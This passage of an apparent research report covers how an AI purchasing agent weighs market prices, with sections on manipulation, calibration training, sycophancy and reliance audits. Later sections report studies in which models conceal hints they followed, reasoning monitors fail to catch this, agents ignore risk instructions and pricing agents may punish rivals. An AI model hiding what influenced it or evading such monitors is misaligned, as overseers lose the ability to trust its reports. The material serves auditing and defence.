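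Randomizing costs money. Suppose the purchasing agent does the opposite of what it thinks best in 5% of cases. When the probability of a strike is 5%, a needless rerouting wastes $30,000, which adds an average of $1,500 to the cost of each decision. When the probability is 53%, randomly failing to reroute adds an average of $3,300. A firm with hundreds of small shipments may accept these costs, but few firms would randomize a decision that puts a factory at risk.

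Without randomization, even a trader with no stake in the decision may profit by causing a bad one. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof of this by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Suppose a firm will use whichever of two ports has the higher price for on-time arrival, and rewards traders for reducing the squared error of that port's price. Port B has a true chance of 80% and a price of 80%. Port A has a true chance of 60% and a price of 30%. A trader who knows the true chances earns nothing by moving A's price to 60%, because the firm still picks B, whose price is already correct. But if the trader pushes A's price to 81%, the firm picks A. The squared error of A's price falls from 0.09 to 0.044, so the trader profits even though the cargo goes to the worse port.

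### Rules for acts that cannot be undone

Safeguards are useful because the purchasing agent's probabilities may be wrong for reasons it hasn't thought of. If its probabilities were always right, safeguards would only hinder it, except for checks that are worth their cost. The cost of safeguards is also worth calculating, since one that blocks many good decisions can lose more money than it saves by preventing mistakes.

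An exposure cap limits how much the agent can spend because of one signal. Suppose ten shipments are bound for the port, and the agent may reroute only three on the strength of one market. If the market's 35% estimate is right, each of the seven shipments left alone costs an extra $30,000 on average, or $210,000 in total. If the market is manipulated and the true probability is 10%, the cap saves $140,000 on average. The cap therefore saves money on average only if the market is wrong in this way more than 60% of the time. Otherwise, it is worth having only if the cost of ten needless reroutings would threaten the firm. Caps make more sense for bets, where one bad estimate can lead to ruin. A cap should cover all contracts on the same event together, since ten contracts on one strike are close to being one bet.

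Ordinary software should enforce the limits on how much an agent can risk. *Prediction Arena* (2026) let AI models trade with real money on live exchanges. Wang and colleagues report that six models with $10,000 each lost between 16% and 31% over 57 days on Kalshi. The models often ignored risk-management instructions in their prompts. The limits that held were built into the code, such as a cap of 15% on any one market.

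If an agent requires a second, independent source, a manipulator has to corrupt both, but the agent also ignores any warning that comes from only one. In the earlier phone call example, rerouting only when the contact confirms the danger saves the agent an average of $9,600 when its estimate is 35%. At 53%, the same requirement costs it about $1,900, because the contact misses a fifth of all strikes. The agent should therefore waive the requirement when its other evidence is strong enough, as long as that evidence doesn't all trace back to one price.

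Waiting gives other traders time to correct a false price. But on Manifold, three quarters of the effect of a random push to the price remained after a week, so waiting a day may achieve little unless the agent uses the time to look for evidence. The cost of waiting depends on how quickly the alternatives disappear. With a 35% chance of a strike and a 10% chance that the last place on the other route will sell out overnight, waiting costs an average of $3,000.

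Human approval helps if the reviewer has information the agent lacks, such as news from a call with the port. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that organizations whose decisions follow automatically from market prices need reviewers, because people who propose a project can distort the prices that decide whether it is approved. But reviewers also reject good proposals. Suppose one proposed rerouting in ten rests on a false price and would waste $20,000. A reviewer who catches half of these saves an average of $1,000 per proposal. If the reviewer also blocks 5% of the sound proposals, each worth $30,000, the average loss is $1,350 per proposal, and review does more harm than good even before counting the reviewer's pay. If the reviewer blocks only 2%, the loss falls to $540, and review is worthwhile if it takes less than $460 of staff time per proposal. Review is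 much easier to justify when a mistake would be larger and permanent. If the agent proposed ending the firm's contract with the port, and doing so on a false price would cost $2 million, the same reviewer would save an average of $100,000 per proposal.

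## How can an agent be trained to weigh signals well?

Trainers have to decide what good weighing looks like before they can reward it. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document on how their models should behave, and both documents describe part of what good weighing involves.

### What developers ask for

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's current framework for its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to be calibrated about its own confidence and to use judgment about tool results, search results and documents. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be skeptical of unreliable websites. If Claude delegates work to copies of itself, it should treat their output as information, not as orders. It can be suspicious of other AI agents once they are clearly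 acting in bad faith.

OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. Under the new version, models should be truthful about their uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Under the previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), instructions inside tool outputs and quoted text had no authority unless someone with authority had delegated it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the two versions and finds this chain of command essentially unchanged. The new list of risks includes manipulation by third parties.

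These rules are clearest about commands. If a web page contains an instruction to reroute the purchasing agent's shipment, the agent should not obey it. But a page that reports a market price of 35% contains no command, and skepticism toward unreliable websites doesn't determine whether the agent's final estimate should be 14% or 31%. Trainers need a numerical target, and the obvious one is the estimate that Bayes' rule gives for what the agent knows about the source. That estimate should change with the source's reliability, but not when only the wording changes.

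### Rewarding honest probabilities

A proper scoring rule is a score that a forecaster can expect to do best on by reporting its true belief. The Brier score is one. If the agent believes a strike has probability p and reports q, its expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when q equals p. With a belief of 35%, an honest report of 35% has an expected loss of 0.228, compared with 0.250 for a report of 50% and 0.290 for a report of 10%.

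A small change to the score can remove the incentive to report honest probabilities. Suppose trainers penalize the absolute error instead of its square. A model that believes an event is 35% likely then has an expected loss of 0.455 if it reports 35%, but only 0.35 if it reports 0%. It would learn to report 0% for every event it considers less than 50% likely.

A standard training method can make the same change by accident. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to a question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Suppose a strike has a 35% chance and the model produces two forecasts, 30% and 40%. If the strike happens, the 40% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.13. If it doesn't, the 30% forecast is better by 0.07. Weighted by their probabilities, these gaps balance, since 0.35 × 0.13 equals 0.65 × 0.07. But GRPO usually divides the scores by their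 spread within the group, so both gaps count equally. Training then pushes the forecast down 65% of the time and up 35% of the time, and it drifts toward zero. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found this overconfidence on simulated data and biological experiments, and showed that removing the division fixes it.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues also removed it in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, another 2025 paper. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on settled forecasting questions, gave it news from before each outcome, and used the Brier score as the reward. The model matched the accuracy of OpenAI's much larger o1 and was better calibrated. Because o1 is an old model by late 2026, the result shows how much this training can improve a small forecaster but doesn't show how good the best forecasters are.

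When a model has to choose an answer as well as state its confidence, the Brier score is not enough. The model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence and lose nothing. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, also from 2025, Damani and colleagues add a point for being correct:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer has probability s of being right and the model honestly says so, the expected reward is s − s(1 − s) = s². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true confidence. On several sets of questions, this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, while ordinary training on correctness made calibration worse.

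The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty has no limit, so adding it to the point for correctness can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest one. An answer with an even chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence gets zero.

### When the model can see the price

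If the training questions come with market prices, a model can score well by copying them. Suppose prices are typically 5 percentage points from the true probability, the model's own forecasts are 15 points off, and the two errors are independent. The best weighted average of the two puts 90% of the weight on the price and improves the expected Brier score by only 0.00025 compared with copying. For events with about a 35% chance of happening, a difference this small would equal two standard errors only after roughly 15,000 settled questions. Training will therefore teach the model to copy prices long before it teaches the model when to deviate from them.

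Trainers can instead reward the improvement over the price:

reward = (price − outcome)² − (forecast − outcome)²

An agent that copies the market price now earns exactly zero, so copying can't be mistaken for skill. Honest reporting is still best, because the agent's forecast doesn't affect the first term. The subtraction also removes much of the luck from comparisons across questions. For an event with a 35% chance, luck alone would make a typical score vary by about 0.14, but it makes the improvement in this example vary by only about 0.015.

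But the subtraction doesn't change which forecast is best, so a model with nothing to add to the price should still copy it. In GRPO the subtraction makes no difference, because the same price is subtracted from every forecast in a group. The new reward makes copying visible but doesn't teach the model to recognize a bad price.

Some versions also reward dishonest reports. If trainers reward improvements over the market's score but don't penalize worse scores, a model whose estimate matches a market price of 35% gets nothing for reporting it. If it reports 100% instead, it gets 0.42 whenever the event happens, or 0.15 on average. Dividing the model's loss by the market's on each question causes the same problem. At a price of 35%, a model whose estimate is also 35% would minimize its expected ratio by reporting 13.5%. A ratio of total scores over a large record, as in the skill score used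 earlier, mostly avoids this problem because no single outcome has much effect on the denominator.

Timing can also make a model look more skilled than it is. If wage talks collapse after the market price was recorded and the true chance rises from 35% to 60%, a model given the news gains 0.0625 on average. That is 250 times the real improvement in the example above, so even a few late articles could dominate training.

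A better remedy is to vary how useful the market price is during training, by withholding it from some questions and replacing it with a stale or manipulated one on others. Trainers can also score two forecasts, one made before the model sees the price and one made after. The first score shows whether the model has any evidence of its own, and the second shows whether it can combine that evidence with the price.

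### Practice on simulated sources

The designer of a simulation can calculate the correct weight for a price, which nobody knows for real questions. The simulation first draws a base rate, an outcome and several pieces of evidence with known likelihood ratios. It gives some of the evidence to the model and some to an artificial source, and the pieces that both receive are their overlap. The source computes its own probability, and the simulation can add a bias to it or replace it with a saboteur's figure. Bayes' rule then gives the estimate the model should reach.

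In the following examples, the model's initial estimate of the probability of a strike is 10%, the base rate is 5% and the source reports 35%. A biased source overstates the log-odds by 0.5. A saboteur's figure carries no information about the strike, and a saboteur is as likely as an honest source to report 35%.

| Source | Shares the model's evidence? | Correct estimate | Reroute? |
|---|---|---|---|
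| Calibrated | Yes | 35% | Yes |
| Biased | Yes | 25% | Yes |
| Biased, 25% chance of sabotage | Yes | 21% | Yes |
| Biased, 50% chance of sabotage | Yes | 17% | No |
| Biased, 25% chance of sabotage | No | 33% | Yes |

The simulation can score the model against the correct estimate instead of the outcome, which removes most of the luck from the score. If the correct estimate is 25% and the model's is 35%, the squared error is 0.01 on a single question. With outcomes alone, it would take about 300 such questions for the difference in Brier score between the two estimates to equal two standard errors.

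There is some evidence that lessons of this kind transfer. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu and colleagues had language models recommend flights to simulated users whose preferences the models had to infer over several rounds. Training the models to imitate a Bayesian program's guesses, including its early mistakes, worked better than training them on the right answers, and the improvement carried over to hotel recommendations and online shopping. But the simulated users were not trying to deceive anyone, and the task involved no source of doubtful reliability.

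The simulation needs to vary widely. Otherwise, a model may learn a shortcut, as Wang and Liu's fine-tuned model apparently did when its old estimate was always the same.

Designers also have to choose how many simulated sources lie, and the model will probably assume the same rate once it is in use. Suppose half of the sources lie in training, but only 2% do in the markets the purchasing agent reads. For the biased source that shares its evidence, the agent would estimate 17% instead of the correct 24% and leave the shipment alone, a mistake that would cost about $8,700 on average. Training on a range of rates and stating the rate in each case should reduce this risk, provided the agent later has a reasonable estimate of the actual rate.

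Source labels are also hard to simulate well. If "expert" and "anonymous account" are equally reliable in the simulation, the model learns to ignore labels, although real ones are informative. If experts are always more reliable, it learns to trust anyone who claims to be an expert. The simulation could make labels informative only when the model can verify them, for example by checking a record of past forecasts or fetching a price directly from the exchange.

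### How training can teach deference

Guo and colleagues ran a small experiment to show how rewards can also do harm. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 800 artificial questions with four possible answers. Some questions came with a hint from one of two sources, and at first the model learned the correct response to each source. A hint from the strong source added 1 to the log-odds of the suggested answer. In one version, a hint from the weak source was pure noise and added nothing.

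The researchers then gave the model a reward of 1 for choosing the suggested answer, whichever source it came from. A penalty with a weight of 0.6 discouraged the model from moving far from its earlier behavior. In theory, the best response to this combination adds

reward / penalty weight = 1 / 0.6 = 1.67

to the log-odds of the suggested answer for both sources. An addition of that size would take the purchasing agent from 10% to 37%. The trained model did respond strongly to the noise source, though still less than to the informative one.

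Training also changed the model's answers to questions without hints, even though this stage included no such questions, because the same network produces both kinds of answer. The final response to a hint was therefore the original response plus the trained change, minus this drift in the answers without hints. Both sources shared the drift, which explained much of why they easily swayed answers to the same questions. The correlation between the two sources' effects was about 0.8, and fell to 0.32 with the drift removed. Training an agent to respond to prices could therefore also alter its prior estimates, so trainers should include questions with no signal.

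The equal reward was deliberate, and Guo and colleagues offer the result only as a possible explanation for how real language models behave. It does show why training should avoid rewarding a model for following a source, since that makes even a worthless source persuasive. Rewarding correct answers gives no incentive to follow noise.

Training on people's preferences can unintentionally reward agreement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and trainers adjust the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes how this training affects sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief.

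In their idealized model, training multiplies the probability of each response by e<sup>βr</sup> and rescales, where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the training. It follows that

odds of agreeing after = odds before × (average e<sup>βr</sup> if agreeing / average e<sup>βr</sup> if correcting)

If the ratio in brackets is 2, a model that agreed with a false belief 20% of the time will agree 33% of the time. One that agreed 1% of the time will agree only 2% of the time, so a model with high confidence in the facts is fairly safe. Strong training gives extra influence to responses with exceptionally high rewards, so a few agreeable responses with such rewards can increase sycophancy even if corrections have a higher average reward.

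The bias comes from the people who compare the responses. When training is weak, whether the reward favors agreement depends on the average log-odds that these people prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. Suppose they prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine kinds of pair, and 1% of the time in a tenth. The average is negative, so the reward favors correction even though people usually prefer agreement. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when users rate responses to their own messages, because they may share the mistake they are rating.

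To find out how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the rest.

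Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in sycophancy is the logarithm of the ratio above, divided by β. In the example, this penalty would hold the model at 20% but would not remove the existing sycophancy.

A user who writes "the market says 35%, so I expect a strike" supplies both a signal and an opinion. A model trained this way could plausibly give the 35% extra weight because the user seems to believe it, though the experiments did not include probabilities. The penalty would be hard to apply here because trainers would have to know that the belief is false, and nobody can say that a 35% chance of a strike is false before the contract expires.

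### Accepting good corrections and resisting bad ones

If a model is trained to be less deferential using only wrong corrections, it can most easily learn to ignore all corrections. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time and its adviser is right 85% of the time. The model would stay at 70% if it ignored every correction and reach 85% if it accepted every one. It could do better than 85% if it learned to tell good corrections from bad ones.

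In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, first released in 2024, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal trained language models both to resist bad corrections and to accept good ones. They had models argue about questions with known answers and let each conversation branch in several directions. They then compared whether holding firm or giving way led to the right answer, and trained models to prefer the better response. Training on only one of the two skills made models worse at the other, and training on both gave the best overall results. The combined training also helped when a strong and a weak model worked together. The stronger model consistently improved the weaker one's answers, whereas without this training the pair's accuracy depended on which model spoke first.

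The purchasing agent rarely has to accept or reject a price outright, so it must learn how much weight to give each price. Conversations about trivia also let a model check a claim against what it knows, but the purchasing agent may know nothing about the wage talks. Simulated sources could provide the missing practice through pairs of cases with identical messages, where the source's record justifies a large adjustment in one case and a small one in the other. A model that gives the same answer to both would lose points on at least one.

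### Weighting in the model or in code

Instead of training the agent to weigh signals, a firm can have ordinary software combine the numbers. The software applies the same formula every time, doesn't respond to a confident tone, and lets the firm see exactly why the estimate moved. It can also update the weight it gives each source based on that source's track record, without retraining a model.

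However, the program uses only the inputs it is given, so it won't account for a newsletter having copied the market's 35%, a contract that excludes lockouts, or a union leader's interview that makes last month's record irrelevant. A language model may detect these things, but its weighting is hidden in its parameters. A rephrased prompt, a new version of the model or a false article can change that weighting.

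A sensible approach is for the model to read the sources and report whether the contract matches the question, which sources repeat one another and what evidence its own estimate rests on. The program then applies the weights and calculates the final probability. Trainers can check the model's reports against known answers more easily than they can check a final probability, and the firm can keep the reports for review.

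Planted evidence can still get in through the reports. Suppose the program starts with the agent's 10% and the corrected market price of 28%, and gives the price a weight of 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 depending on whether the model describes the market as thin, ordinary or deep. The three estimates are 14%, 19% and 26%, and the agent reroutes only if the model describes the market as deep. A manipulator might therefore be able to cause a reroute by publishing an article that praises the market's depth, without moving the price. The program should take the depth directly from the order book and use the model only for judgments that require reading.

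Dividing the work this way lets training focus on what code can't do. For a source with 200 settled forecasts, a fitted correction is easy to compute and inspect, so there is little reason to train a model to imitate it. A trained model is more useful when a source has no record and comes with only a page of text about who runs it. But its judgment will then depend heavily on the kinds of sources in its training data, so the program should limit how far an unknown source can move the estimate.

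## How can an agent's reliance on signals be audited?

A firm can read the weights that a program uses to combine signals, but it can only find out how much weight a language model gives each signal by experiment. A reliance audit changes a signal or its description, holds everything else fixed, and measures how the agent's estimate and action change. The audit doesn't need settled disputes, so a firm can run one before the agent spends any money.

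### An audit of the purchasing agent

The auditor chooses a fixed set of tasks, such as 40 port disputes, and records the agent's estimate and action on each one without any signal. The auditor then adds a signal and varies, one at a time, its number, the source's name, the source's stated record, and whether the signal's evidence overlaps with the agent's. Guo and colleagues used a similar design and kept the question, suggested answer and order of options the same in every condition.

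An audit should use the same kind of prompt that the agent gets in normal use. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) includes one prompt that reports a source's claim and asks what the model thinks now, and another that tells the model to update more for reliable sources. An audit that used the second prompt would partly measure how well the model follows that instruction.

The table shows invented results for one dispute in which the agent's estimate without a signal is 10%. The middle columns give its average estimate when the signal is 5%, 20%, 35% or 60%. The slope is the change in the agent's log-odds per unit change in the signal's log-odds.

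| Source described in the prompt | 5% | 20% | 35% | 60% | Agent's slope | Correct slope | Correct estimate at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major exchange, calibrated, has all the agent's evidence | 7% | 15% | 22% | 35% | 0.59 | 1 | 35% |
| Unknown website, same record and evidence | 8% | 12% | 16% | 22% | 0.35 | 1 | 35% |
| Major exchange, past prices unrelated to outcomes | 8% | 13% | 18% | 26% | 0.42 | 0 | 10% |
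| Major exchange, calibrated, separate evidence | 7% | 15% | 23% | 36% | 0.60 | 1 | 53% |

This agent gives too much weight to its sources' names and too little to their records. According to the prompt, the auditor has verified both records, so the agent should respond the same way to 35% from the website as to 35% from the exchange, but it reroutes for only one of them. It also reroutes at a price of 60% even when the exchange's prices are worthless.

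The last row shows why the auditor should compare the estimates as well as the slopes. If the exchange has separate evidence, the correct slope is still 1, but the correct estimate at 35% rises to 53%, while the agent's estimate hardly changes.

Research on how people take advice often uses a ratio instead of a slope. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports that people moved 38% to 44% of the way toward advice. This result excludes cases where the advice was close to the person's own forecast, and each ratio was limited to between 0 and 1. For an agent, those limits would hide any movement past the signal or away from it.

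### Placebos, noise and the number of runs

Any added text might change the agent's answer, so the audit needs a placebo. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a short passage about a town library. The auditor can also add an irrelevant percentage, such as the share of the port's containers that carry furniture. If the agent's estimate rises with that percentage, part of its response to the market would occur with any number.

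Repeated runs show how much the answers vary by chance. If σ is the standard deviation of the agent's log-odds across runs of one prompt, and the auditor runs each price n times, the standard error of the slope is

σ / √(n × S)

where S is the sum of the squared distances of the signals' log-odds from their mean. For the four prices here, S is 5.98. If σ is 0.4, the auditor needs 42 runs per price for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between two slopes. A difference of 0.2 needs only 11.

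An auditor usually learns more by adding disputes than by repeating runs of the same one. Suppose the effect of the source's name on the slope varies between disputes with a standard deviation of 0.2. The auditor could detect an average effect of 0.1 with 40 disputes and five runs of each prompt, which takes 1,600 runs, or with 74 disputes and one run of each prompt, which takes 592. The second design would still require repeating a few prompts to measure the noise between runs.

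The auditor measures the action by counting how often the agent reroutes. If the agent never reroutes in 200 runs, the log-odds of rerouting are negative infinity and useless for comparisons. Guo and colleagues avoid this by adding 0.5 to both the number of runs with rerouting and the number without, which here gives log(0.5/200.5), or about −6.

Two agents with the same estimate may also respond differently to new evidence. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses of an unfamiliar coin and someone who has seen twenty in forty may both expect heads half the time. But if both initially considered every bias equally likely, another head should raise the first person's estimate to 60% and the second's only to 51%. Li and colleagues gave nine open models the results of 64 tosses, either as a list or as a count of heads and tails, then showed them new tosses. They used the models' responses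 to calculate the weight given to the old results, measured in new tosses. It should have been 64 in both forms, but it ranged from 20 to 53 for the list and from 9 to 151 for the count. When the models first reasoned and wrote down the counts, it ranged from 58 to 67.

An agent may replace a source's record of 200 forecasts with a one-line summary in its memory. Its estimate may stay the same at first, but when new evidence arrives, the agent may abandon that estimate too easily or hold it too firmly. An auditor can check for this by giving the agent the same new evidence with the full record and with the summary, then comparing how much its estimate changes.

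### When the agent doesn't mention the signal

Reading an agent's explanation takes less work than running an audit, but models often leave out what influenced them. In a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and others, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended that experiment to 12 open-weight models, which answered multiple-choice questions with hints toward a wrong answer. When a hint changed the answer, the models' reasoning acknowledged it 70% of the time on average, ranging from 40% to 90% across models. The rate was 79% for hints from a stolen answer key, 54% for hints from a professor, and 36% for hints presenting the wrong answer as the model's own earlier answer.

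These rates depend heavily on how the hints are worded and how the reasoning is judged. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75% of the hints in Young's version, which used more explicit wording. For the professor hints, the measured rate was 97% with a method that began with a keyword search, but 54% with a language model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. An auditor should decide beforehand whether a passing mention of a hint counts as acknowledging it.

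The models mentioned the hint even less often in their final answers than in their reasoning (29% versus 88%, by a rough keyword count). Young describes this as suppression, but the answers may omit the hint simply because they are short. Either way, a manager who reads only the agent's summary would usually not learn about the hint.

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They measured how often a model followed a hint without acknowledging it, then subtracted how often it chose the same answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. The models that followed hints most often were not the ones that concealed them most often, so an auditor has to measure both rates.

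The purchasing agent's auditor can do the same subtraction. Suppose the agent reroutes in 10 of 100 runs without a market price and in 60 of 100 with one, and doesn't mention the price in 25 of those 60. The price then caused at least 15 reroutings (25 minus 10) in which the agent didn't mention it, provided that the price never prevented a rerouting that would otherwise have happened.

Dhoot and colleagues also tried hints that a model had to work out, for example by arithmetic. For most models, unacknowledged use of these hints was little more frequent than chance. Opus 4.8 still followed many of them but almost always acknowledged doing so. This is encouraging for monitoring reasoning to catch complicated misbehavior. But a market price requires no calculation, so it is closer to the simple hints.

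Models are also less likely to record their reliance on information from tools, which is how an agent usually gets a price. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models identical evidence of a person's preferences, either in the user's message or as a tool's output. When the answer followed the preference, every model was less likely to record the decision to follow it if the evidence had come from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The study also compared how often models followed the preference without recording the decision when the evidence came from each source. A prompt to attribute information to its source narrowed this second gap in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models had become less likely to record their reliance on the user's message.

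A second model that reads the reasoning doesn't solve the problem. In the same study, GPT-5.6-Luna scored transcripts for signs that the answer had followed a preference. It would score a transcript where this had happened above one where it hadn't 71% to 73% of the time. For evidence from tools, access to the reasoning didn't detectably improve the monitor's performance. The study concerned preferences rather than probabilities, but its results are a good reason for the purchasing agent's auditor to rely on changing the price and measuring the response.

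### BASIL and the model's own probabilities

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) use a benchmark that doesn't require knowing whether the predicted events happened. They ask a model for the probability of an event, then for the probability of some evidence if the event happens and if it doesn't. Bayes' rule combines these answers into the estimate the model should give after seeing the evidence. For example, suppose a model puts the probability of a strike at 10%, and the probability that a meeting fails at 60% if a strike is coming and 20% if not. After learning that the meeting failed, it should put the probability of a strike at 25%.

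The model then gives its actual estimate under three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with a named person who expects the event, and with a user who expects it. The log-odds difference between the last two estimates measures how much more the user's opinion influences the model than the named person's does. The user had more influence on all six models in the main comparison. The difference was 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which would hardly change an estimate of 10%, and 1.16 for the smallest Llama model, which would raise 10% to 26%. The tasks were predicting how conversations end and judging moral and cultural acceptability.

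The user's opinion sometimes made the estimates more consistent with Bayes' rule. Suppose the model in the strike example gives 15% instead of 25% after the failed meeting, and a user's opinion moves it to 25%. The error disappears only because two mistakes canceled out. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the average error rose by 0.032 in cases where the model had already moved its estimate too far and fell by 0.091 where it had not moved it far enough. Neither effect was visible in the average over all cases, which changed by only 0.004.

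Because the benchmark tests consistency rather than accuracy, a model with absurd beliefs about failed meetings can pass. The benchmark also does not account for any information in the opinion itself, so it would count a justified response to a well-informed colleague as an error. To use it for a market price, the auditor would have to treat the price as evidence too.

Atwell and colleagues also trained the smallest Llama model on its own most consistent estimates. The user's extra influence fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the influence of the named person rose from about zero to 0.66. An auditor who tested only the user's opinion would have missed this increase.

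### Steering that an average hides

Suppose the purchasing agent makes 1,000 decisions a year about ports where the chance of a strike is 10%, and a carrier pushes the agent's estimate to 35% in ten of them. Each push adds 0.0625 to the expected Brier score for that decision, so the yearly average rises by about 0.0006, while luck alone makes it vary by about 0.008. The agent's accuracy therefore looks normal, even though the ten reroutings waste $200,000 on average. If other outsiders push estimates in helpful directions, average accuracy may not fall at all, as in the planted-news experiments.

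An auditor can find which signals a decision depended on by rerunning it from stored inputs with one signal removed at a time and seeing whether the action changes. The auditor can then check who gained from the decision. For example, if an agent rerouted ten shipments, and all ten decisions depended on one thin market and benefited one carrier, that deserves investigation, although a real scare at one port could produce the same pattern.

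*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) uses a related method on language models that trade or set prices. The same high prices can arise whether or not agents punish rivals for undercutting them. To tell these cases apart, the study runs copies of a market with the same random seeds, forces one agent to deviate in one copy, and compares the other agents' behavior across the copies.

An agent's stored inputs must include the text that accompanied each number. In *Market Signal Injection* (2026), altered market commentary shifted the prices that AI agents set in simulated markets, even though the commentary named no target price, and the shifts spread as competitors responded. A log of the numbers alone would not have revealed the cause.

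### A decision log

An entry for the port strike might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will a strike close this port in the week the ship arrives? |
| Signal | 35%, from a bid of 31 cents and an offer of 39 |
| Source and origin | Exchange's own data feed |
| Time of last trade, time of reading | 09:12, 09:15 |
| Estimate before | 10% |
| Signal after correction | 28% |
| Weight on the signal | 0.7 |
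| Estimate after | 21% |
| Action, and action without the signal | Reroute; stay |
| Model and prompt version | Recorded by the software |
| Outcome | Whether the port closed; how the contract settled |

Ordinary software should write the log. If a language model weighs the signals, the software should calculate each signal's weight from the model's estimates before and after it sees the signal, instead of using a weight the model reports. Once disputes settle, the firm can compare each source's accuracy with that of the agent's earlier estimates on the same questions.

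The firm may need years to find a problem from those scores, but it can detect a change in the agent's weighting within a day by rerunning a fixed audit. With 20 runs at each of the four prices, and the same noise as before, a change of 0.16 in the slope is about three standard errors. If the firm checks 20 sources every week and uses three standard errors as its alarm threshold, it should expect about three false alarms a year. With a threshold of two standard errors, it should expect about 47. The firm should also rerun the audit whenever the model or prompt changes.

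The firm can test how the agent handles a failed feed in a copy of the system that can't spend money. It can supply last week's price with its original date, then the same price with today's date. It can also send 3.5% instead of 35%, a price for another port, or nothing. The agent should reject the price with the old date and the price for the wrong port. The firm can't expect the agent to recognize every false date from the price alone, so it should check whether the agent compares the price with another source or notices that nobody has traded. If the agent falls back on its own estimate, the log should record that the signal was missing, because a missing signal could otherwise be mistaken for a reassuring one.

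### Record-keeping rules in finance

Bank supervisors have issued the most relevant guidance, but it has large gaps. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced guidance from three US banking agencies in April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. The new guidance covers testing and monitoring models and comparing their results with outcomes. But it excludes generative and agentic AI, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It also sets no enforceable standards. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that supervisors will criticize a bank only when they link insufficient risk management to unsafe practices or violations of law.

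The guidance doesn't count simple arithmetic, or rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it, as a model. If a bank uses a language model to read the sources and a program to apply hand-picked weights, it could therefore argue that the guidance covers neither. A program with statistically fitted weights would be harder to exclude.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* asks banks to consider the combined risk of models that rely on the same data or assumptions. Ten agents that rely on the same market price also pose this combined risk, even if each passes its own audit.

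A separate framework from the OCC (2026) helps examiners evaluate banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including agents, and has sections on monitoring, testing and auditability. In *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, Pape (2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. All of this is for banks, so it doesn't require a freight buyer to keep a decision log.

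### Test awareness and missing benchmarks

An agent may behave differently if it recognizes an audit. Gema and colleagues found that 11 of their 15 models mentioned being tested in fewer than 5% of answers in every condition, but Kimi K2.6 did so in 14% of answers in one condition. Removing those answers barely changed the results. However, models could plausibly recognize a test without mentioning it, since they often don't mention hints either. Replays of real decisions are harder to recognize as tests than invented disputes. The firm could also withhold the price at random from some low-stakes live decisions.

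For many real signals, nobody knows the correct weight, but an auditor can still check whether an agent is consistent. In the port-strike example, a market price of 35% can lead to estimates from 14% to 53% under different reasonable assumptions, so the auditor can't call an estimate of 22% wrong. But if the agent estimates 22% when the price comes from a major exchange and 16% when the same price comes from a website with the same verified record, the auditor can call that inconsistent. It is also an error to count the same evidence twice or to reach a different estimate when the same reports arrive in a different order, whatever the correct weight is.
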